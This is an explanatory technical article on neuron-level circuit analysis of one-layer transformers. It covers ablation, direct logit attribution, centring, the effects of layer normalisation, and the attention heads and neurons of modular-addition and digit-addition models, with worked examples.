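# Neuron-level circuit analysis of a one-layer transformer: attention heads, MLP neurons and the skip connection

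## The parts of a one-layer transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols from a fixed list) and computes a score for every token that could come next. Large language models are transformers with dozens of layers. A one-layer transformer has only one, which contains two kinds of part: attention heads, which move information from one position in the sequence to another, and neurons, which process each position separately. Together, the neurons are called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Heads and neurons all add their outputs to one running total. In the simplest models, the final scores are a linear function of that total, so an analyst can split any score into the contributions of individual heads and neurons.

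Neuron-level circuit analysis uses this split to work out how a model arrives at its answers. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit as a set of components in the model's computational graph, and the connections between them, that jointly contribute to some behaviour. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the notation that many later papers follow. They worked mostly on models without an MLP, and wrote that they had had much less success in understanding MLP layers. Later researchers made progress with the neurons by studying small models of arithmetic.

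### The modular-addition model

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a useful example, a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. This means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. The input is always three tokens, "a b =", where a and b run from 0 to 112. The model's answer is whichever of the 113 numbers gets the highest score at the "=" position. Each position has a vector of 128 numbers (the model's width). The model has four attention heads, each working with vectors of 32 numbers, and 512 neurons.

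Only 113 × 113 = 12,769 different inputs exist. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them, roughly 3,830 pairs, and tested on all the others. Training ran for 40,000 passes over the whole training set with AdamW, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a setting that keeps pushing the weights towards zero. The model fitted its training pairs early and got the test pairs right only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and it was what the paper set out to explain. The final loss on the test pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is close to perfect. (The model gets there by turning the numbers into angles and adding the angles.)

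Researchers choose models of this size because they can run every possible input and inspect every weight. Running every input makes averages over inputs exact and lets anyone check a claim about all inputs. Inspecting every weight is feasible because the sizes above come to about 227,000 parameters in total. The short list of tokens helps as much as the small parameter count. A matrix that links each input number to each output number has 12,769 entries here. For a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Elhage and colleagues put the equivalent matrix at about 2.5 billion entries. They compared their understanding of such a model to knowing how to query a large database, because they understood the algorithm but nobody could remember all the contents.

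*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes modular addition as a standard testbed for toy interpretability research. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses the same complete table of pairs, split into a training and a test set, but with a simpler network without attention heads. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) use an even smaller model on a different task. Its width is 2, so they can plot every internal vector as a point on a page. Using such small models limits how widely the findings apply. Nanda and colleagues note that their own analysis took significant manual effort and that the measures they derived are specific to small networks on one algorithmic task.

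### One input, step by step

For example, the input "5 7 =" has the answer 12. The 5 is at position 0, the 7 at position 1 and the "=" at position 2.

The model represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the token's own place. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix W_E picks out one column of 128 numbers, the token's embedding. The model then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position. Without it, "5 7 =" and "7 5 =" would give the same output, which would work for addition but not for subtraction, where order matters. The sum, x0, is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which the embedding, the attention heads and the MLP all add their outputs. The residual stream does no computing itself, and Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel between the parts that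 do.

The attention heads come next, and each does two calculations. The first determines how much weight each position gets. The head multiplies x0 at the "=" position by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and x0 at every position by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key is that position's attention score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1. (Standard transformers first divide the scores by the square root of the head dimension. Nanda and colleagues leave that constant out of their equations, and W_Q can absorb it.) The second calculation determines what information the head moves to "=". The head multiplies x0 at each position by a matrix W_V to get a value of 32 numbers, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by a matrix W_O.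 It then adds the resulting 128 numbers to the residual stream at "=".

Mahajne and Moldwin's model illustrates both calculations. Its inputs are sequences of plus signs and whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the correct token after each plus sign is the most recent even number. In the trained model, the queries of the plus signs lie close to the keys of the even numbers and far from those of the odd numbers, and the position vectors shift attention towards the most recent even number. The value from that position then supplies the number.

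In many descriptions of attention, the heads' results are joined end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding up the outputs gives exactly the same vector. We can speak of a single head's contribution only because of this identity.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions, and Nanda and colleagues compute the loss only at "=". After the heads, the only vector that affects the loss is therefore the residual stream at "=", called x1 here. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in x1, using its own row of the matrix W_in as the weights. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The ReLU function keeps the sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero if not, and the result is the neuron's activation.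 The neuron then multiplies its own column of W_out by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream. Because the activation is never negative, a neuron always shifts the stream in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the computation depends on where the neuron axes lie. Barez and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis. One could rotate it, together with every matrix that connects to it, without changing any output, so none of its 128 coordinates has the kind of special role that a single neuron may well have.

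Finally, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into 113 logits, one raw score per possible answer, and another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a probability on the correct token about 2.4 parts in ten million below 1.

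Written out, with t(j) for the one-hot token at position j, p(j) for the position vector and A_h(j) for the attention weight that head h gives to position j, the whole model is:

```
x0(j)  = W_E t(j) + p(j)
x1     = x0(2) + Σ_h W_O W_V [ Σ_j A_h(j) x0(j) ]
N      = ReLU(W_in x1)
x2     = x1 + W_out N
logits = W_U x2
```

Each head h has its own W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. In the modular-addition model the matrices have these sizes:

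| Matrix | Rows × columns | Converts |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | 128 × 113, plus a column for "=" | token to embedding |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | 32 × 128 in each head | residual stream to query, key, value |
| W_O | 128 × 32 in each head | averaged value to residual stream |
| W_in | 512 × 128 | residual stream to pre-activations |
| W_out | 128 × 512 | activations to residual stream |
| W_U | 113 × 128 | residual stream to logits |

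These equations omit the biases, which are constants that this model's MLP adds before the ReLU and again after W_out. Omitting them does not make the equations less general, because a weight on a coordinate that always equals 1 has the same effect as a bias.

Layer normalisation is a more serious complication. Most transformers apply it before a component takes its input from the residual stream. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes a version that subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result by learned amounts. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so a large output from one head changes how much every other head contributes. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the divisor into the neighbouring weights and treat the divisor as a reweighting that varies with the input. Nanda and colleagues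 trained their model without layer normalisation, so the sum is exact for that model.

### The two skips

In two places in the equations, the model adds a component's output to what was already there. Each is a skip connection, a route by which information goes around a component. Mahajne and Moldwin call them the first and second residual.

The attention skip, the term x0(2) in the second equation, carries a position's own embedding past the attention heads. In the modular-addition model that position always holds "=", so the skip carries the same 128 numbers whatever a and b are. The neurons therefore receive all their information about a and b from the heads.

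The MLP skip is the term x1 in the fourth equation. It carries the embedding and the head outputs past the MLP to the unembedding. A head can therefore affect the logits both by changing the neurons' activations and through this skip. The direct path is the part of the logits that passes through both skips, W_U x0(2). Nanda and colleagues found that their model makes little use of the MLP skip but needs the attention skip, so the claim that "the skip connection" is unimportant is true of their model only if it refers to the MLP skip.

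### Ablation, margin and variance explained

Researchers test whether a component matters by replacing its output and running the rest of the model as usual. This is called ablation, and the result can depend on the replacement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on "5 7 =", 3 on "60 2 =", and 1.5 on average over all inputs. On "5 7 =", zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to 1.5, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, such as the 3 from "60 2 =". *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) defines these operations for single neurons. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines them for larger components and estimates the mean from 20,000 samples, separately at each token position. For modular addition, one can average over all 12,769 inputs instead.

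Replacing a head's output with zero is the simplest ablation, but its effect is often the hardest to interpret. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The difference is large for a head that adds nearly the same vector every time. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats Neel Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. The later weights are fitted to a stream that includes the 100, so removing it can wreck the output even though the head carries no information about the input. In the paper's own model, mean ablation of the first-layer heads raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that their outputs hardly depended on the input.

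*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends mean and resample ablation for these reasons, and because both keep the model closer to its normal activations. Mean ablation can still give a neuron a value it never takes. For example, a neuron that is always either 0 or 8 may average 4. *Thinking Sparks!* used only zero ablation because the mean versions often barely separated one group of heads from another. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head under complete removal. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits in language models with zero ablation and found that their conclusions held when they repeated the work with mean ablation.

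Loss measures the damage from an ablation over many inputs. For a single input, it is often more useful to look at the margin, which is the correct token's logit minus the logit of a given wrong token. If the model gives 12 a logit of 25 and 13 a logit of 5 on the input "5 7 =", the margin is 20, and the softmax makes 12 about 485 million times as probable as 13. If all 112 wrong answers trailed by the same amount, a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ would correspond to a margin of almost exactly 20. Because the margin is a difference of two logits, it splits into a sum over components just as the logits do. The loss doesn't split this way because it is computed by applying a softmax and a logarithm to the logits.

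The last measure applies when an analyst has a formula for what some part of the model computes. The fraction of variance explained is the share of a quantity's variation over inputs that the formula reproduces:

```
FVE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)
```

Suppose a neuron's activations on four inputs are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a formula predicts 0, 2, 4 and 5. The squared errors sum to 1 and the squared deviations from the mean of 3 sum to 20, so the formula explains 95% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to ten weighted sums of their model's neuron activations and explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. A high percentage shows that a formula tracks a quantity closely, but not that the model uses that quantity, and the unexplained few per cent may matter more to the answer than their size suggests. Nanda and colleagues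 therefore also replaced the neurons' real activations with formulas and measured the loss again.

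## Splitting the logits into contributions

The model's equations end with logits = W_U x2, where x2 is the residual stream at the last position after the heads and the MLP have added their outputs. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part by the matrix and adding up the products. Write x0 for the initial stream at the last position, r_h for the vector that head h adds there, and b_out for the bias that the MLP adds after W_out. Then:

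```
logits = W_U ( x0 + Σ_h r_h + W_out N + b_out )
       = W_U x0 + Σ_h W_U r_h + W_U W_out N + W_U b_out
```

The third term still lumps all the neurons together. The product W_U W_out is the neuron-logit map, W_L, which has 113 rows and 512 columns in the modular-addition model. Column i lists how much one unit of activation of neuron i changes each logit. Multiplying W_L by the activations N means scaling each column by its neuron's activation and adding up the results, so the full sum is:

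```
logits = W_U x0 + Σ_h W_U r_h + Σ_i N_i W_L[:, i] + biases
```

For modular addition this gives 517 terms besides the biases: one for the direct path, four for the heads and 512 for the neurons. Each term is a list of 113 numbers, one per possible answer. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution. Elhage and colleagues noted that the neuron part also works for the last MLP layer of a deeper network, because only the unembedding comes after it.

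The sum is exact even though the model contains nonlinear functions, because the softmax in each head and the ReLU in each neuron act before the contributions are added. A neuron's contribution can't be split among the heads in the same way, because ReLU acts on the neuron's total input. Suppose one head adds 3 to a neuron's pre-activation and another subtracts 2. The activation is then 1, but applying ReLU to the two amounts separately gives 3 and 0, so there is no single correct way to divide the neuron's contribution between the two heads.

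### Centring over the output tokens

A large term in the sum may have no effect on the model's answer, because the softmax ignores any constant added to every logit:

```
exp(z_k + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)
```

A component that adds the same constant c to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the factor exp(c) appears in the softmax's numerator and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels. To remove such constants, analysts take each component's logit contributions and subtract their mean over all output tokens. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) gets the same result by subtracting the average row of the unembedding matrix W_U from the target token's row before multiplying.

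The following example uses invented numbers. A model has two heads, three neurons, no biases and three output tokens, A, B and C. The neurons' columns of W_L are (3, 3, 3), (2, 0, −2) and (−4, 5, 2). On one input, the correct token is A and the neurons' activations are 2, 1.5 and 0.

| Component | Raw contribution to A, B, C | After centring | Effect on margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0, 3, 0 | −1, 2, −1 | −3 |
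| Head 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | −1 |
| Head 2 | 4, 1, 1 | 2, −1, −1 | +3 |
| Neuron 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 3, 0, −3 | 3, 0, −3 | +3 |
| Neuron 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 14, 12, 4 | 4, 2, −6 | +2 |

The raw sum and the centred sum give the same probabilities, about 88% for A, 12% for B and almost nothing for C. Deleting neuron 1 would not change any probability, because its centred contribution is zero, even though its raw contribution to the correct answer is 6 and no other component adds more than 4. Neuron 3 has the largest single weight of the three neurons, 5 for token B, but it is inactive on this input. Head 1's centred contribution to A is 0, but it still matters because it raises B, which cuts A's margin over B by 1.

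Chen and colleagues explain that centring makes the number measure how much a component raises the target's probability, rather than just its raw logit, but this is only roughly right. If a component changes the logits by a small vector v, the log-probability of token k changes by about v_k − Σ_j p_j v_j, where p_j is the probability of token j. This formula subtracts a probability-weighted mean, while centring subtracts a plain mean. In a language model, nearly all of the thousands of tokens are implausible at any point, and they dominate the plain mean. If a component lowers the logit of every implausible token by 5 and leaves two plausible ones unchanged, each plausible token gets a centred contribution of nearly +5, although its probability hardly changes.

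Margins avoid this problem. A constant added to both logits cancels in the subtraction, so the last column of the table is the same for raw and centred logits. Chen and colleagues skip centring when they study a difference between two logits. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which splits language models' scores into finer parts, also relies on this cancellation. But a margin requires the analyst to pick a wrong token for comparison, and a component can matter for one margin and not for another. Neuron 2 adds 3 to A's margin over B and 6 to A's margin over C.

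The contributions add up only in logits. *IG-Lens* (2026) points out that direct logit attribution can't give a component's share of a probability, because the softmax is strongly nonlinear. Adding 2 to one token's logit, with the others unchanged, raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%. The paper proposes integrating the model's gradients through the softmax instead, which gives contributions that add up in probabilities.

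### What layer normalisation changes

Many models apply layer normalisation to the stream just before the unembedding. With d for the width of the stream, σ for the standard deviation of its entries, and γ and β for the learned scale and shift, the logits become:

```
logits = W_U [ γ ⊙ (x2 − mean(x2)) / σ(x2) + β ]
       = W' x2 / σ(x2) + W_U β

where  W' = W_U diag(γ) (I − 11ᵀ/d)
```

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and 1 is a column of d ones. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are both linear, so one can fold them into a new unembedding matrix W'. The shift β only adds a fixed vector to the logits. A model with layer normalisation needs both this centring, which uses the mean over the coordinates of the stream, and the centring described earlier, which uses the mean over the output tokens.

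The divisor σ stays outside W' because it varies with the input. The usual solution is to run the model on an input, record σ, and treat it as a constant for that input. In principle, the contributions then add up to the logits. *Sparse Readout Prism* does this for a related normalisation, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their mean. In its worked example, the contributions add up to 0.04 logits more than the true margin of 4.31.

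All contributions on a single input share the same divisor, so it does not affect their ranking. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes this point about heads, and adds that the rescaling varies from one step of the text to the next. An average over many inputs therefore gives extra weight to inputs with a small divisor. Elhage and colleagues also mention that paths through different sets of normalisations are hard to compare. This problem can arise even in a one-layer model, because a head's direct contribution passes through only the final normalisation, while its contribution via the neurons also passes through the one before the MLP.

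The fixed divisor causes larger errors when it is used to estimate what the logits would have been without some component. Removing a component changes σ, which rescales everything that remains. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for each attention head in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared the head's contribution to the correct token's logit, calculated with the recorded divisor, to the actual change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recalculated the divisor. On average the two differed by 49% of the typical size of the actual change (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

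Baroni and colleagues then removed layer normalisation from the model. They replaced one divisor at a time with a constant and fine-tuned after each replacement, because replacing them all at once ruined the model's performance. In the resulting model the error was exactly zero, as the algebra predicts. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the models without normalisation had losses about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model on a filtered test set. The 49% figure describes the heads of one 12-layer model and may not carry over to a one-layer model, but it shows that contributions can add up correctly and still be poor estimates of the effect of removing each component.

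Layer normalisation can also let a component change the probabilities when its centred contribution is zero. Suppose the three-token model divided its stream by a number that is 1 without neuron 1 and 1.25 with it. Neuron 1 still pushes all three logits equally, but it now also shrinks the centred logits from (4, 2, −6) to (3.2, 1.6, −4.8), and the probability of A falls from 88% to 83%. Baroni and colleagues identified three such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, which have large output weights and push all logits about equally. Researchers call them confidence neurons. Replacing each one's activation with its average raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without layer normalisation.

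### The direct path as a table of next tokens

The direct path, W_U x0, is the simplest term because it depends only on the current token and its position. Ignoring position, it is W_U W_E t, where t is the one-hot vector of the current token, so each token selects one column of W_U W_E. This matrix has one column for each possible current token and one row for each possible next token.

Elhage and colleagues introduced this table through a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows each other token in the training text. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, the ideal table holds the logarithms of these frequencies. If Y follows X 75% of the time and Z follows it 25% of the time, the table reproduces those frequencies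 by giving Y a score of ln 0.75 (about −0.29), Z a score of ln 0.25 (about −1.39), and every other token a very low score.

In a model with heads or neurons, the table no longer matches the bigram statistics, because the other parts also predict some of what follows the current token and the direct path supplies the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often helps with pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". They also warned that, despite the name "unembedding", W_U is not the inverse of W_E. If it were, the direct path would predict that every token repeats.

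The modular-addition model uses only the "=" column of its table. Its direct path can therefore slightly raise the logits of some answers on every input, but it can't help distinguish 5 + 7 from 60 + 2.

### A correct answer that no path ranks first

The direct path has a much larger role in language modelling. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on English text and computer code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream of width 256, four heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons. It has about 2.9 million parameters and was trained on about 98 million tokens. It has no layer normalisation or biases, so the logits are exactly the sum of the contributions from the direct path, the heads and the neurons.

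Turner and colleagues give the example of ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter, where the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". They multiplied the output of each path by the unembedding to find its highest-scoring token. This was " Mrs" (with a leading space) for the direct path, "ely" for the four heads together, and "ATION" for the MLP. None of these is right. The MLP's token would produce "ACETYLCHOLINATION", which is not a technical term, and "ely" is in lower case although every token so far has been in capitals.

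"E" wins because all three paths give it a fairly high score. The numbers below are invented, since only the order matters here, and they show how this can happen:

| Next token | Direct path | Heads | MLP | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Mrs" | 5 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| "ely" | −1 | 5 | −2 | 2 |
| "ATION" | 0 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| "E" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Listing each component's top tokens, a common first step in interpreting it, would mislead here. An analyst might conclude from the lists that the MLP completes nouns in "-ation" and that the direct path has something to do with titles, but neither guess would explain the prediction. Training adjusts the weights to improve the sum of the paths' contributions, so a path can keep a high score for a wrong token as long as the other paths cancel it.

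The direct path's scores are also a sum of two parts, one from the token "IN" and one from its position in the text. The largest entry in the column for "IN" is for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Adding the position's scores moves " Mrs" to the top. Turner and colleagues attribute entries like "utions" to compression. The table has nearly 16.8 million entries, but the two matrices that produce it contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so the model can't set each entry independently. Turner and colleagues also measured which entries help the model's predictions and which hurt them.

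Cancellation can also happen inside a component. In the worked example from *Sparse Readout Prism*, the last layer of a language model adds only 0.7 logits to the margin. That layer's output can be split into features, which are directions in the stream that a second network has learned to pick out. Features related to verifying and checking add 3.5 logits, but other features, including one group for "assume" and similar verbs, cancel most of that. A component with a small contribution may therefore have little effect or have large effects that nearly cancel.

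### Contributions and causal effects

A contribution measures what a component added to the logits in one run of the model, but not whether that addition was necessary. The two are closely linked for neurons in a one-layer model without normalisation. Only the unembedding comes after a neuron, so setting its activation to zero removes its contribution from the logits and changes nothing else.

Even then, a neuron with a large contribution may not be necessary. Suppose that on some input, the modular-addition model's logit for the correct answer is 20 higher than for any wrong answer, and one neuron contributes 3 of that 20. Removing the neuron reduces the margin to 17 and raises the loss on that input about twentyfold, from about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, but the model still gives the right answer with near certainty.

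Contributions also use zero as their baseline, so a component that adds the same vector on every input can get a large score. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small with a method they developed, which starts from each component's contribution to a logit and passes the credit back to the earlier components that produced it. They applied it to sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Alice", and then to matching sentences in which no name occurs twice. Earlier experiments had already identified the heads responsible for the answer by replacing activations and measuring the effect. In layers 2 to 6, the known components appeared among the sources of credit 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the sentences without a repeated name. Components in the first layer (layer 0) received similarly high credit on both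 kinds of sentence, which suggests that they act like a bias and have little to do with working out the name.

The same paper has evidence that splitting the stream into parts can predict causal effects fairly well. Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component's output fed into later heads and MLPs, then removed that output from the later parts' inputs and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the score and the drop in prediction quality was between 0.72 and 0.96 within layers. The scores measure connections between components, not contributions to the logits, but they suggest that a split from a single run is a good way to choose which components to test. Chen and colleagues say that it should complement interventions rather than replace them.

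An attention head's direct contribution to the logits can also differ from its effect on them. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* lists what a head's direct score misses in a deep model: layer normalisation rescales the head's output, later heads can amplify or cancel it, and later MLPs can transform it nonlinearly. A one-layer model has no later heads, but its MLP comes after the heads, so a head whose direct contribution is close to zero can still determine the answer by changing which neurons are active.

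## What the attention heads contribute

An attention head affects the logits directly, through the skip connection around the MLP, and indirectly, through the MLP neurons. In the sum of logit contributions, the head's term includes only its direct effect. The indirect effect is part of the neurons' terms.

Both routes start from r_h, the vector that head h adds at the last position. Multiplying it by W_U or by W_in gives:

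```
W_U  r_h = Σ_j A_h(j) · W_U  W_O W_V x0(j)     (straight to the logits)
W_in r_h = Σ_j A_h(j) · W_in W_O W_V x0(j)     (into the neurons)
```

Each x0(j) is a token embedding plus a position vector. The token part of the second line contains the product W_in W_O W_V W_E, the head-neuron map. In the modular-addition model, each head's map has 512 rows and 113 columns, excluding the column for "=". The column for a number shows how much each neuron's pre-activation would change if the head gave that number all of its attention. If a head gives 5 a weight of 0.6 and 7 a weight of 0.4, it adds 0.6 times the column for 5 and 0.4 times the column for 7 to the pre-activations, plus a part that depends only on the positions.

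The map is a virtual weight, an effective connection between two components found by multiplying the matrices between them. It has 57,856 entries, but because the head's value vector has only 32 numbers, all 113 columns are mixtures of at most 32 patterns over the neurons. The map gives the effect of attending to a token but excludes the attention weights, so finding how much the head attends to that token also requires W_Q and W_K.

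### Pre-activations split exactly, activations do not

Adding up all the inputs to the neurons gives the full vector of pre-activations:

```
W_in x1 + b_in = W_in x0(2) + b_in + Σ_h W_in r_h
```

This split among the heads is exact on every input. In the modular-addition model, the last position always holds "=", so the first two terms are constant and together act as a threshold for each neuron.

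ReLU then breaks the split. Suppose three heads add +1.0, −0.4 and +0.1 to a neuron's pre-activation and there are no other inputs. The total is 0.7, and so is the activation. Removing one head at a time gives:

| Input removed | Pre-activation | Activation | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | |
| +1.0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.7 |
| −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

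Removing the largest input lowers the activation by 0.7 rather than 1.0, because the activation can't go below zero. The changes from removing each head separately sum to −0.4, but removing all three together lowers the activation by 0.7.

A head's effect is easier to misjudge when the neuron is inactive, because the head may matter by keeping the neuron off, which a list of active neurons would not show. If the second head added −1.5 instead of −0.4, the total would be −0.4 and the neuron would be off. Removing the first head would then leave the activation at 0, while removing the second would raise it to 1.1.

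### The four heads of the modular-addition model

Nanda and colleagues worked out what each head in their model does, starting with the attention weights. On average, the "=" token gives 0.1% to 0.4% of its attention to itself, and removing that attention doesn't affect performance. The rest goes to the two input numbers, a and b, so the softmax effectively depends on only two scores.

Each score is simple too. The query always comes from "=", so it is the same vector on every input, and the score at position j depends only on the token there and on the position:

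```
score(j) = C[token at j] + D(j)      where C = W_Eᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q x0(2)
A(0)     ≈ sigmoid( C[a] − C[b] )    where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
```

C is a lookup table with one entry for each of the 113 input numbers. The head's attention to a depends only on the difference between two entries. The second line drops the position part D. Keeping D would make the weights unequal when a and b are equal, but formulas that assume equal weights in that case fit the model well, so the difference is probably small.

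When plotted against a, the table looks like a wave. A wave of frequency k, such as cos(2πka/113), completes k cycles as a goes from 0 to 113. The embedding matrix consists almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the model make significant use of five of them, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are its key frequencies. A single wave explains between 92.4% and 99.1% of the variance in each head's table C. For the attention weight on a, Nanda and colleagues fitted this formula, with w = 2πk/113:

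```
A(0) ≈ 0.5 + α [cos(wa) − cos(wb)] + β [sin(wa) − sin(wb)]
```

It explains 97.9% to 99.1% of the variance. The table below also applies the fitted formula to the input "5 7 =".

| Head | Frequency of attention | Variance explained | Formula's weight on 5 | Frequencies in the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 99.0% | 1.04 | almost only 35 |
| 1 | 42 | 98.5% | 0.89 | all five |
| 2 | 52 | 99.1% | 0.36 | almost only 52 |
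| 3 | 42 | 97.9% | 0.12 | all five |

The formula gives an attention weight of 1.04, slightly above the maximum of 1, because it treats the sigmoid as a straight line. The differences C[a] − C[b] run from about −5 to 5, and the sigmoid curves visibly over that range, but the best straight line still explains 97.5% of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with this line, the test loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷, so the model's performance doesn't depend on the sigmoid's curvature.

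The straight line also makes it possible to see what the heads compute. Write v(a) for the vector that a head adds when it attends only to a, and write the attention weight as one half plus g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave. The head's output is then:

```
A v(a) + (1 − A) v(b) = ½ [v(a) + v(b)] + [g(a) − g(b)] [v(a) − v(b)]
```

The last term multiplies a function of one number by a function of the other. In heads 0 and 2, g and v are waves of the same frequency, so the product contains terms such as cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb). Adding angles requires these terms, because cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). A head with constant attention weights would have g = 0, so it would supply no products.

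Heads 1 and 3 also multiply, but their products cancel. They attend at the same frequency with nearly opposite coefficients, so the weights they put on a add up to almost exactly 1 on every input (0.89 + 0.12 in the example, up to fitting error). Their vectors v are almost the same, so adding the two outputs leaves just v(a) + v(b), which contains waves at all five key frequencies but no products. Nanda and colleagues concluded that these two heads enlarge the embedding. They speculated that weight decay favours a small W_E and that the model uses the two heads to make up for it.

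The heads therefore supply products at only two of the five key frequencies, 35 and 52. At 14, 41 and 42, the neurons receive separate waves for a and b and have to multiply them. The model still depends on its heads, since setting all their outputs to zero raises the loss to 24.3.

### Whole-number addition: heads that fetch digits

Attention heads have a different role when the model adds long whole numbers, because the answer has several digits and each depends on particular pairs of input digits. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with three heads on five-digit sums such as "54321+77779=132100". Each character is a token, so each sum has 18 positions. The model predicts the answer from left to right, so it has to produce the leading digit first even though carries start from the rightmost digits.

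Quirke and Barez first found where the calculation happens. Zero ablation at positions 0 to 10, before the question is complete, left the average loss at 0.07. At positions 11 to 16, it raised the loss to between 0.32 and 1.18, depending on the position. They also removed all the heads at one position at a time and recorded which answer digits were wrong. Position 12 holds the first answer digit and predicts the second. Removing the heads there made only the second digit wrong on 97 test questions, and no other pattern of errors occurred more than 7 times.

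The attention weights suggest which input digits each head supplies. At the position that predicts the thousands digit, one head attends to the two thousands digits, another to the two hundreds digits and another to the two tens digits. At the next position, all three move one column to the right. According to Quirke and Barez, the heads supply the following:

| Column | Information | Possible values |
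|---|---|---|
| Thousands | last digit of the sum | 10 |
| Hundreds | whether the sum is below 9, exactly 9, or at least 10 | 3 |
| Tens | whether the sum is at least 10 | 2 |

For example, suppose the thousands digits are 3 and 4, the hundreds digits are 5 and 4, and the tens digits are 6 and 7. The tens produce a carry, which raises the sum of the hundreds from 9 to 10. This produces another carry, so the thousands digit of the answer is 8 instead of 7.

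The MLP would then combine the three results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorised the correct digit for each. They say they have not proven this experimentally and leave a detailed ablation of the MLP to future work. The neurons may well do more than look up a combination. A head with fixed attention weights only adds a vector for one digit to a vector for the other, so its output can't jump when the digits' total reaches 10. Unless the attention weights change with the digits in a suitable way, the neurons also have to detect the carries.

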